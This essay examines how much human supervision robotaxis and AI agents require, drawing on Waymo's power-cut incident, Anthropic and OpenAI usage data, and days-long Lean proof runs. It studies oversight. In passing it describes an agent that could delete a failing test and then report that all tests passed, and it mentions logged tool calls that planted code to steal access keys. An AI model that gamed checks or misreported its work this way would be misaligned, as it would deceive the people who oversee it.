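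When remote advice fails, a company may have to send someone to drive the car away, and all the cars need cleaning, charging and repair. In its letter, Waymo mentions mechanics, depot staff, security guards and professional drivers who test the technology, and says that remote agents are a small part of the total. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, about 25 times its ratio of remote assistants to vehicles. Cleaning a car isn't supervisory attention, but retrieving a stuck one surely is, and a company could reduce its remote staffing by leaving more stuck cars to the roadside crew.

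Remote advice can also introduce errors. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey notes that federal investigators found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The companies had all assured the senator that their software would reject dangerous advice. Learning theory usually assumes that the mentor is right, but a mentor who answers in seconds from a few camera images will sometimes be wrong.

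### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they also send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and response times lengthened. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for confirmation, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them related to traffic lights. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it after the others.

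SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals. It also described "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

The director of the city's emergency department told a hearing that the department had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times during the surge and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Because a single event had raised demand for remote advice, roadside help and telephone support at the same time, Waymo couldn't easily move staff from one group to another.

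The cars themselves had mostly worked. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Confirmation checks that take a few seconds of human time in a small fleet can require more time than the staff have in a large one. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution early in its deployment and said afterwards that it was adapting them to its current scale.

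Average demand is the wrong basis for staffing. Suppose, for example, that 800 cars share 20 remote agents and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. A car drives for an hour between requests on an ordinary evening, but for only five minutes during a power cut.

| | Ordinary evening | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Agents needed to answer everyone promptly | 7 | 73 |
| Average wait with 20 agents | almost none | 14.5 minutes |
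| Cars waiting in the queue | almost none | 580 |

Twenty agents are three times as many as the fleet needs on an ordinary evening, but during the power cut almost three quarters of the cars are standing still. The queue stops growing only because a car that is already waiting sends no further requests.

A larger fleet needs fewer staff per car as long as the cars need help independently of one another. By standard probability, 15 staff would be enough for the 800 cars about 99.9% of the time. Ten times as many cars would need only about 92 staff, not 150, because their busy moments rarely coincide. But in a power cut that affected every car, the larger fleet would need about 730. Sharing staff across a fleet therefore saves attention only when the cars' problems are unrelated. Copies of the same AI agent may be especially prone to shared problems, since an outage at one online service or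 a faulty update could stop thousands of them in the same minute.

California's legislature has considered both fixed staffing ratios and requirements based on peak demand. Earlier versions of its bill SB 1246 required one remote worker for every three cars and then for every five, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. At one to five, a fleet of 3,000 would need 600 people on duty, more than eight times as many as Waymo had, and the number would grow in proportion to the fleet however rarely the cars needed help. The text that CalMatters reproduces instead requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This requirement is closer to the real problem, but network capacity is of little use without people to respond.

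A company can also reduce peak demand for remote staff. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says in its letter to Markey that it makes fewer cars available when its remote staff are too busy. Waymo can now mark a whole district as having no power, which informs every car there of the outage and reduces the number of requests. One person's decision can then replace thousands of confirmations, much as one ruling on an image lets a platform remove every copy. A single decision can do this only when somebody has recognised that the cars share a problem. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, but the next surge may have a different cause.

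### How the attention rate came down

Waymo's 11 seconds of remote staff time per mile followed a long period of closer human supervision. By early 2020, the company had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, nearly all of them with a test driver. At 20 mph, that is a million hours of supervision. Spread over the first 127 million driverless miles, a figure from Waymo's letter, those hours add 28 seconds per mile, more than twice the remote staff time. Spread over a billion miles, they would add less than four. Attention per mile does fall as the fleet drives further, but counting only today's remote staff leaves out most of the human attention used so far.

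Some of that early attention went into reducing the need for later help. Motional, whose self-driving cars typically still have a human supervisor on board, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and only about 6% now. It attributed the drop to the cars getting better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. Motional uses paths its staff have reviewed as training data, like the robot fleets that learn from shared corrections. The percentages don't show how far the total number of sessions fell, since a category's share also shrinks if the others grow.

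Test driving doesn't end when a service opens, however, because the supervised miles justify removing the driver only on roads similar to those where the cars have been tested. A Level 4 company therefore limits where its cars may go, and they meet new situations each time it expands the area. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo grew from six US cities in February 2026 to 15 by August, and that its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for. In November California ordered the company off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Requests per mile may fall for years within a fixed area, but for a company that keeps expanding, the rate depends on how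 quickly the cars learn compared with how quickly it adds unfamiliar roads.

A remote worker can respond late if the vehicle can stop safely on its own. The driver in Tempe had 5.6 seconds to react. By contrast, an Aurora truck that gets no reply from its remote staff is designed to pull off the freeway and wait, so a slow answer delays the truck but shouldn't cause a crash. Without such a fallback, one person could not serve 23 moving cars, because two of them might need help in the same few seconds.

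A stop that is safe for a robotaxi's passengers can be dangerous for other people. Fifty cars that each wait at a junction for two minutes can block an ambulance, while a single one is only a nuisance. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others during the December power cut, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Remote assistance works badly in that situation if each car is handled as a separate case.

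AI agents differ a lot in whether they have a safe place to stop. A coding agent that works on its own copy of a project can usually pause overnight with little harm, so its supervisor can answer in the morning. An agent protecting a failing server can't, because the damage continues while it waits. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database might leave it unusable, so its supervisor would have to be available for the whole move, even if the agent almost never asked for help.

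## Usage records and workplace studies of AI agents

Waymo can count the people who help its cars, because they do little else. Most people who supervise AI agents also have other work, and nobody records when they switch between the two. Researchers therefore infer attention from software logs of events such as approvals, interruptions and the time an agent spends waiting for a reply. Most of the published records come from the companies that sell the agents.

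### What Anthropic recorded

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, analyzes these records. Anthropic can follow sessions of Claude Code, its own product, from beginning to end, and it sampled 500,000 sessions, 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) by agents that customers had built on its models. It cannot reliably join those calls into runs, so it judged each one separately. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so Claude read them and sorted them into categories.

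A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. It rose smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Users were probably also giving Claude Code bigger jobs as they came to trust it.

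The flat median turn length matters more to how attention scales than the growing tail of long turns. If every turn lasted 45 seconds, a person would have to send 80 messages per hour of agent work, and an eight-hour session would need eight times as many messages as a one-hour session. If every turn lasted 45 minutes, the person would need to send a message only once or twice an hour. Hardly anyone used Claude Code with turns that long in early 2026, and even those turns were much shorter than a run of several days.

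### From approving actions to interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with 20% for new users, but they also interrupt more turns (9% against 5%). Anthropic takes this pattern as a sign that experienced users are still actively monitoring the work. A less reassuring explanation is that approving every command becomes impractical, so people stop doing it and react only when a problem is obvious.

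The logs would be identical whether experienced users supervise less or watch the screen instead of approving each action. Suppose a turn contains ten actions, an approval takes five seconds and an interruption takes two minutes. A new user who approves every action and interrupts 5% of turns spends an average of 56 seconds per turn. An experienced user who approves nothing and interrupts 9% of turns spends 11 seconds, about four fifths less. If that user also watches the screen for the 45 seconds the agent is working, the average is again 56 seconds.

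Many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. They interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17% of cases, because they already had enough help in 7%, to take the next step themselves in another 7%, and because they had changed the requirements in 5%. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply context or a correction in only about 3% of turns.

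The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. Anthropic counted only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such people may have been more willing to trust a coding agent from the start, in which case the curve partly reflects differences between users rather than changes in the same users as they learn. Anthropic also cautions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so new users may approve each action manually only because they haven't changed the settings.

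Supervision of tool calls also drops as the work gets more complex. A person was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

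But the drop is small compared with the growth in the work. Suppose the edit takes three calls and the compiler takes 3,000. At these rates, a person is involved in about 2.6 calls for the edit and 2,010 for the compiler, so involvement grows almost in proportion to the work, about 770-fold compared with 1,000-fold. Anthropic treats the percentages as upper limits because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, for example when an agent was processing a message that a person had written. Nobody could carefully approve 2,010 calls for one program, so impracticality probably explains most of the fall in approvals. It is much less certain whether people now watch the agent instead.

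The best evidence that less intervention can be harmless comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If people had just become careless, one would expect more failures. However, Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, and a session with an unnoticed fault can look like a success. The models also improved during those months, so the fall in interventions doesn't show that an agent needs less help as a run goes on. Interventions per session can also fall while the hourly rate stays the same, if sessions get shorter.

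### Questions from the agent

Claude Code also stops to consult the user, and does so more often than users interrupt it. Both become more common as tasks get more complex, but the agent's questions increase faster. It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), to clarify a vague request (13%), to ask for passwords or access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%). A supervisor who wrote clearer instructions and arranged access beforehand might avoid up to a quarter of these stops. Choices between approaches are harder to settle in advance, because the supervisor may not know about them until the agent has started.

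More questions on harder tasks could fit any of the growth patterns. Building a compiler takes far more steps than making a one-line edit, so if the number of questions only rose from one to two, the growth would be strongly sublinear. If the number of questions per turn doubled, questions would grow faster than the work. Either is possible because Anthropic sorted tasks by complexity, not length.

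Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that some of the stops may come from a feature that makes it present a plan before starting. In the *HiL-Bench* experiments, agents missed many of the gaps they should have asked about, so a user who gets plenty of questions can't assume they are the right ones.

Engineers also have to sort agents' requests by urgency. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an Anthropic engineer who compares agents to children who ask for a juice box to be opened as urgently as they report a bleeding finger. If twenty agents each send three requests a day, and an engineer needs 30 seconds to see what each one is about, sorting them takes half an hour a day before any are answered. Anthropic's staff have tried using another agent to sort the requests. That could save most of the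 half hour, but the engineer then depends on the sorting agent to recognise which requests are urgent.

Learning theorists count each query as one unit of the mentor's effort and assume that the agent asks only when its algorithm gives it a reason to. For an engineer supervising twenty agents, unnecessary questions take time away from necessary ones.

### Irreversible actions

Supervisors could save a lot of attention if they had to approve only irreversible actions. In Anthropic's February study, Claude judged 0.8% of the sampled tool calls to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a run of 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones. Reviewing those at a minute each would take 80 minutes, compared with about 167 hours for all 10,000. Review time would still grow in proportion to the length of the run, but at less than a hundredth of the rate of reviewing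 every action.

The 0.8% figure is a weak basis for such a policy. Claude judged each call without seeing the whole run, and edits that are reversible individually can be irreversible together, for instance if an agent changes a database and later replaces the backup with the changed version. Some reversible actions also do lasting harm. If an agent makes a private folder public for an hour, strangers may copy the files before the agent makes it private again.

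The average also hides large differences between jobs. Software engineering made up almost half of the calls, and because the sample consists of single calls, runs with many file edits count for more. An agent that answers customers may send something irreversible every few steps, so its supervisor would save little time by reviewing only the irreversible actions.

Anthropic also had Claude score the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Routine checks of a system's health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. In these two cases, people gave agents more freedom where mistakes would do less harm, as they should under the harm-budget calculation. But there were exceptions, including the group with the highest risk score, 6.0, which involved planting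 hidden code to steal access keys and scored 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest groups were safety tests, though it can't tell tests from real attacks in its records.

Overall, 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and 73% seemed to have a person involved. A safeguard can work without anyone's attention once it is set up. Restricting permissions for a week-long run, for example, may take ten minutes at the start and no time afterwards.

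### Interventions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents. An AI classifier estimated how long each delegated task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight human hours involved at least one intervention.

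If interventions came at a constant rate and exactly half of all six-hour tasks needed at least one, there would be one for every 8.7 hours of human working time. A forty-hour task would then need between four and five on average, and 99% of such tasks would need at least one. If the rate instead fell on longer tasks, so that a forty-hour task needed only two on average, 86% of them would still need at least one. The share of tasks with any intervention therefore approaches 100% for long tasks whether or not attention grows more slowly than task length. OpenAI would have to publish the number of interventions per task, and preferably the minutes they took, to distinguish the two patterns.

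The figure also covers only successful tasks with a clear outcome, so it excludes any time researchers spent trying to correct an agent that failed.

Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). This doesn't necessarily mean people were more involved than at OpenAI, because the two companies counted different things. Google DeepMind counted a one-sentence correction the same as a rewrite, and a code change could be a few lines or the result of a week's work. Both figures do show that agents at these companies did not usually work alone after receiving their instructions.

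OpenAI also measured the total time agents ran in its research organisation. Before June 2026, they ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work. The total includes subagents, which other agents start to do part of a job.

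The 3.1 is an average over people who use agents very differently. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, while those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth, roughly twelve times as much. Heavy users can't work twelve times as many hours, so they must give each dollar's worth of agent work much less attention than the median researcher does, unless the median researcher barely supervises.

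Agents now do some of the supervision themselves, as OpenAI's researchers increasingly delegate the job of watching experiments run. Agents also save some human attention that counts of interventions don't measure. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the company's main support channels, and one team has stopped holding help sessions because attendance had dropped. If an agent takes ten minutes of a researcher's time but saves a colleague 30 minutes, staff save 20 minutes overall, even though supervisory attention rises.

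### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026), Anthropic's study of its own staff, found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research departments, the ratio was 19 to one. According to Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), the researchers counted only sessions that employees had started and taken part in, added up the hours of all subagents, left out waits of more than 30 minutes, and assumed that every employee worked 40 hours a week.

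These ratios set an upper limit on the attention rate, because people can spend at most all their working time on supervision. The table includes the October figure for OpenAI, 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day.

| Staff | Agent-hours per human hour | Most attention possible per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research, mid-August | 3.1 | 19 minutes |
| OpenAI research, October | 5.7 | 11 minutes |
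| Anthropic, all staff, August | 6 | 10 minutes |
| Anthropic research, August | 19 | 3 minutes |

At OpenAI, the ceiling on human attention per hour of agent work fell from more than an hour to 11 minutes in about five months. Actual attention must be well below the ceiling, since these people also attend meetings and do their own work. If Anthropic's employees worked 60 hours a week instead of 40, its two ceilings would rise to 15 and about 5 minutes. The ceiling falls whenever people run more agents, whether the runs are long or short, so its fall is not evidence that longer runs get less attention per hour.

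### Agents waiting for people

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that Claude sessions at Anthropic spent about 80% of their elapsed time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck for what agents produce.

The 80% figure is weak evidence for that conclusion, which may still be right. An agent that works for 45 seconds and then waits three minutes is idle 80% of the time. If the user spends those three minutes reading the answer and deciding what to do next, they are supervising the agent, and its idle time doesn't show a shortage of attention.

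Nights and weekends could also account for much of the waiting. Suppose an engineer gives an agent a three-hour job at three in the afternoon and reads the result at nine the next morning. The agent has then waited for 15 of the session's 18 hours, or 83%, even though the engineer did not neglect it. This explanation fails if the 80% figure excludes waits longer than half an hour, as the count of agent-hours does. If the figure includes them, time outside working hours might explain most of it.

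Some waiting is harmless. Hochstein notes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A paused coding session uses almost no resources, whereas a robotaxi waiting at a junction blocks the road. An employee might sensibly open ten sessions, expecting only three to be useful. Waiting is harmful only if it delays work that somebody needs, and idle time alone doesn't measure that.

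### Reading everything the agents write

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take employees to read a week's output from their own agents. They assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups.

| Employees | Hours to read one week's output | Share of output that a 40-hour week would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | All of it, with 28 hours to spare |
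| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | All of it, with 14 hours to spare |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 93% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 9% |

Reading the week's output, about 6.4 million words, would take 424 hours. A week has 168 hours, so an engineer who read around the clock would cover about 40% of it. An engineer who read for one working day a week would cover less than 2%.

The cost models assumed that anyone who reads all of the agents' output must spend at least the time it takes to read it. Engineers and researchers at Anthropic clearly spend less than that. Their attention can't be growing in proportion to their agents' output unless they were already reading only a small sample.

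Engineers may not need to read all of an agent's output, which includes commands, replaced drafts and comments on its own progress. If the finished work made up 2% of the words, an engineer reading 250 words a minute could read all of it in about eight and a half hours. But reviewing code often takes longer than reading prose at that speed, and the finished work may not contain the evidence a reviewer needs. For example, an agent might delete a failing test and then report that all tests passed. The final report would look fine because the record of the deletion would be in the other 98% of the output.

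Marketing staff have a much better case for reading everything, because they could do it in 12 hours and the public will read some of the text. Whether people can check all of an agent's work thus depends heavily on the department, which a single figure for a whole company would hide.

### Time spent managing agents

Wilmers and colleagues use the term "meta-work" for tasks such as writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning and reviewing other agents' work, and building dashboards to track it. The share of meta-work rose from 10% to 22%, and was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%.

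News reports differ on what the 22% figure measures. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes it as a share of interactive Claude sessions, which agrees with the method in Park's summary, where an AI classifier identified chats about managing agents from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which retells a Guardian article, instead says that employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents. If an employee spends ten hours a week in Claude sessions, 22% of that is about two hours, compared with about nine hours for 22% of a 40-hour week.

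The measure also covers only part of supervisory attention. It doesn't count an hour spent checking a contract Claude wrote as meta-work, because the chat is about the contract, but it does count building a dashboard, even though the dashboard may save other people time for months. So the rise from 10% to 22% shows that employees are spending more of their sessions on steering and on tools for monitoring, but not that they supervise more overall.

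Some of this work could make attention grow sublinearly. If writing instructions takes two hours and saves five minutes of correction per run, it takes 24 runs to recover the time. But instructions go out of date when the model or the job changes, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic employees start on harder problems as soon as a new model is available. They may then have to rewrite the instructions before they have recovered the time spent on the old ones.

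Meetings also take up more of the time that employees could spend on agents. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. The increase is 16% among technical staff who manage nobody, so the growth of management can't fully explain it. Wilmers and colleagues suspect that engineers now do more strategic work, which takes more conversation. For someone who had ten hours of meetings in a 40-hour week, a 20% increase cuts the time for everything else from 30 hours to 28, while the agents' output has multiplied.

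### A company studying itself

Anthropic sells the agents whose work it measured. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, and that the newspaper noted the company might list on the stock market as soon as November. A ratio of six agent-hours to one employee-hour is good advertising. So is the finding that people are the bottleneck, since it implies that the agents could do even more if customers reorganised around them.

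Anthropic published totals and charts but no raw data, so outsiders can't test how much the results depend on its definitions. For example, the count of agent-hours might be much lower if each session counted once, however many subagents it started. The company also tripled in size within a year, which could have increased meetings and the need for written instructions even without AI.

Outside checks would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish regular figures on how well it oversees its agents and give several independent organisations access to its internal data. METR has already published an independent assessment, dated October 2026, of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The assessment covers speed rather than supervision, but it shows that a laboratory can let outsiders examine how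 its staff use agents.

### Records from outside the laboratories

Findings about engineers at AI companies generalize poorly to other workers, because these engineers know the models unusually well, have easy access to them and mostly produce software, which they can test. Anthropic warned in its February study that people may be slower to stop approving each action individually when checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

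Interviews cover a wider range of workplaces but seldom measure how many minutes people spend supervising AI. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews that the company's economists conducted at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often required reorganising roles. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, reports that one approach was to move employees towards tasks that AI can't yet do. Anthropic's sample leaves out companies that don't use Claude, including any that gave it up because supervising it took too long.

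Hiring fewer junior staff could affect supervision later. At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 27% of new technical hires to 9%, while managers looked more for judgment and the ability to work independently. Hochstein objects that senior engineers have to come from somewhere. This is Bainbridge's problem over a longer period. People learn to judge the work by doing it, so companies that hire only people who can already judge it depend on other employers to train them.

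Cawley also reports that workers can feel watched when their leaders push AI. This is a problem for any study based on logs, because employees who know that their employer counts approvals or agent-hours may start more sessions than they need or approve requests quickly to look productive. The records would then show more agent use and faster review without any change in the quality of supervision.

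The companies that make the models usually hold the logs of how people use them outside the laboratory. In a report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people, Anthropic puts average use at 20 hours a week. People spend half a working week directing and checking this one tool if they are at the keyboard for all of that time, but they could spend far less if the 20 hours include time when Claude works while they do something else.

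In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026), a developer working alone, timed one night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a note-taking app in 14.6 hours, or about 80 minutes each. One agent acted as manager. For each feature, it started a new agent, approved that agent's plan, and merged the result after two AI reviewers had checked it. Another agent then used the records to assign every second to a category, with an expected error of about 10%.

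In Blahunka's overnight run, the model worked only 26% of the time. The other 74% is close to Anthropic's 80% waiting time, but here another agent approved the plans and gave the go-ahead for the next feature. Much of the remaining time went to tests, builds and checks in a simulated phone. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features. Agents can evidently spend most of their time waiting even when people aren't the bottleneck, so a company that hires more supervisors to reduce idle time might need faster tests instead.

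The 14.6 hours cover the agents' running time and leave out any time Blahunka spent writing instructions beforehand and trying out the features afterwards. If preparing took an hour and checking took ten minutes per feature, Blahunka would have spent 170 minutes on that night's work, and 280 minutes if there had been twice as many features. Automating the approvals would have removed the interruptions during the run, but the checking time would still have grown in proportion to the number of features.

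### Attention given and attention needed

Usage records can show how often people approved an agent's actions, interrupted it or answered its questions. With a good record of working hours, they could also show how many minutes this took. They don't show how much attention the runs needed, because a log contains only the faults that someone noticed.

Wilmers and colleagues come closest to measuring this. In a study that Park describes, they compared code written by agents with code that the same person had written by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. The agents' code was no more likely to be deleted or reversed later. Engineers were committing about five times as many changes as in December 2025, so they were presumably spending less time on each one, and the comparison suggests that this did not make the code worse.

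The comparison of deletion and reversal rates isn't conclusive. Engineers choose what to delegate and may keep the riskiest changes for themselves. People also delete or reverse code only after they find something wrong with it. If everyone reads less, they will find fewer faults in both agent-written and human-written code, and the two rates can stay equal while the number of undiscovered faults grows.

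Total supervision time also depends on how much work people produce. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's engineers said that they used Claude in 60% of their work, spent slightly less time on each kind of task, and produced considerably more. An employee who produces twice as much with the same supervision per item spends twice as long supervising. Supervision time can therefore rise even if agents have not become harder to supervise, and a fall would not prove that they have become safer.

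A company could use random audits to measure how many faults its supervisors miss. An expert might spend a full day on each of 200 finished runs of different lengths and count the faults that the ordinary supervisor missed. Suppose supervisors give long runs a tenth as much attention per step as short ones. That is enough if they miss equally few faults per step in both, but if they miss five times as many per step in the long runs, they should have spent more time on those runs. The audit would take 1,600 hours, or less than half an hour per employee at a company with Anthropic's 3,500 employees.

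## Case reports of agents running for days

Case reports follow one project from its instructions to the final check, whereas usage records average over thousands of mostly short sessions. Several case reports from 2026 describe runs lasting from one day to three and a half weeks, mostly in mathematics and cryptography. These reports usually describe who was involved but seldom give the number of hours those people worked.

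### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a version of his proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The run lasted from 7 to 17 August and produced about 13 million lines containing 29,511 theorems, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

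Anthropic reports that Tianyi Peng, one of its researchers, directed the agents with occasional short instructions, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". People also offered encouragement, and a human reviewer commented on the argument. The humans wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents decided what to prove next and checked one another's statements.

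Anthropic doesn't report how many hours people spent on the run, but we can calculate an upper limit for Peng. At 16 hours a day, Peng would have spent 176 hours on it. If 50 agents worked throughout, they put in 13,200 agent-hours, so each agent-hour got at most 48 seconds of Peng's attention. At half an hour a day, that falls to 1.5 seconds. The upper limit for Anthropic's research departments as a whole was about three minutes per agent-hour.

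This leaves out a lot of earlier work. As with Waymo's test drivers, much of the human attention came before the run that made the news. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which others and which still need a proof. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group, names four people who built the platform. The agents also adapted 106 files from two earlier formalisation projects.

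Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a repeat run in which 1,000 agents proved the theorem in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. Their proof was a seventh as long as the first one. Software checked every command before it ran, and the agents received 19 automatic reminders of the time left. Each reminder also encouraged them to keep going, as people had done in August.

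The repeat doesn't show that steering was unnecessary in August. Its agents ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements used, and 47 lemmas from the first proof. Someone had to choose and prepare these materials, so some of the human attention moved from the run to the preparation.

### What a proof checker leaves for people

At five seconds a line, reading 13 million lines would take one person about nine years of full-time work. Nobody has to read them to know that the proof is correct, because Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems.

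Mistakes during the run can waste computing time, but they can't remain in the finished proof. On the last day, one agent approved another's lemma although it was false as written. A third agent found a counterexample before any agent tried to prove the lemma. Otherwise the agents might have spent hours on it, and Lean would have rejected every attempt. In the cost models' terms, the share of faults caught (d) is close to 1 for individual steps, and checking them takes no human time.

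Prove2Me had checked each theorem separately, so Anthropic's team recompiled all of them the next morning and built them as a single project the day after. They then ran one outside tool that confirmed the theorem's statement matched a reference version, and another that repeated the check with an independently written kernel.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human project to formalise the same theorem, also compiled the proof. His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores. His Xena post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), explains what people still have to check.

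The main task is to check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Lean's manual makes the same point and adds that users have to trust the libraries the proof relies on. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The statement looks right but is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

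This slip would do little harm, because no proof of a false statement will compile. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a trivial proof of it.

A proof can also be correct but establish something other than the headline result. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary.

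### Finite simple groups in 24 days

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version, 43.1 million lines long, of a proof that originally ran to about 15,000 pages. The proof shows that mathematicians have a complete list of the finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries.

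People gave the agents an initial blueprint of the proof. The project page, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), lists 31 contributors, four of them core, but doesn't give the hours each worked. The project would have taken 768 hours of human time if only the four core contributors worked on it, for eight hours on each of the 24 days, and 5,952 hours if all 31 kept that schedule. It could therefore have needed anywhere from a few times to more than a thousand times as much human time as the Fermat run.

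Some of the work came from faults in the original proof. The agents' translation exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments and many minor ones. Axiom discussed the errors with several of the mathematicians whose work the proof rests on, which shows that a checker can create work for experts as well as save it.

This theorem's statement is also much harder to check than Fermat's, because it has to define every group on the list, including 26 that belong to no general family. According to Xena, about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code contain the definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right.

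This is good evidence that no faulty definition left a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and no proof could exist. But a definition that covered too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof.

The table shows roughly how much code a person has to understand to know what a formal statement means. It assumes that each line takes one minute and that Lean's main library, which human experts have checked, can be trusted.

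| Statement | Lines to understand | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1 | 1 minute |
| A full cryptographic protocol | about 1,000 | 17 hours |
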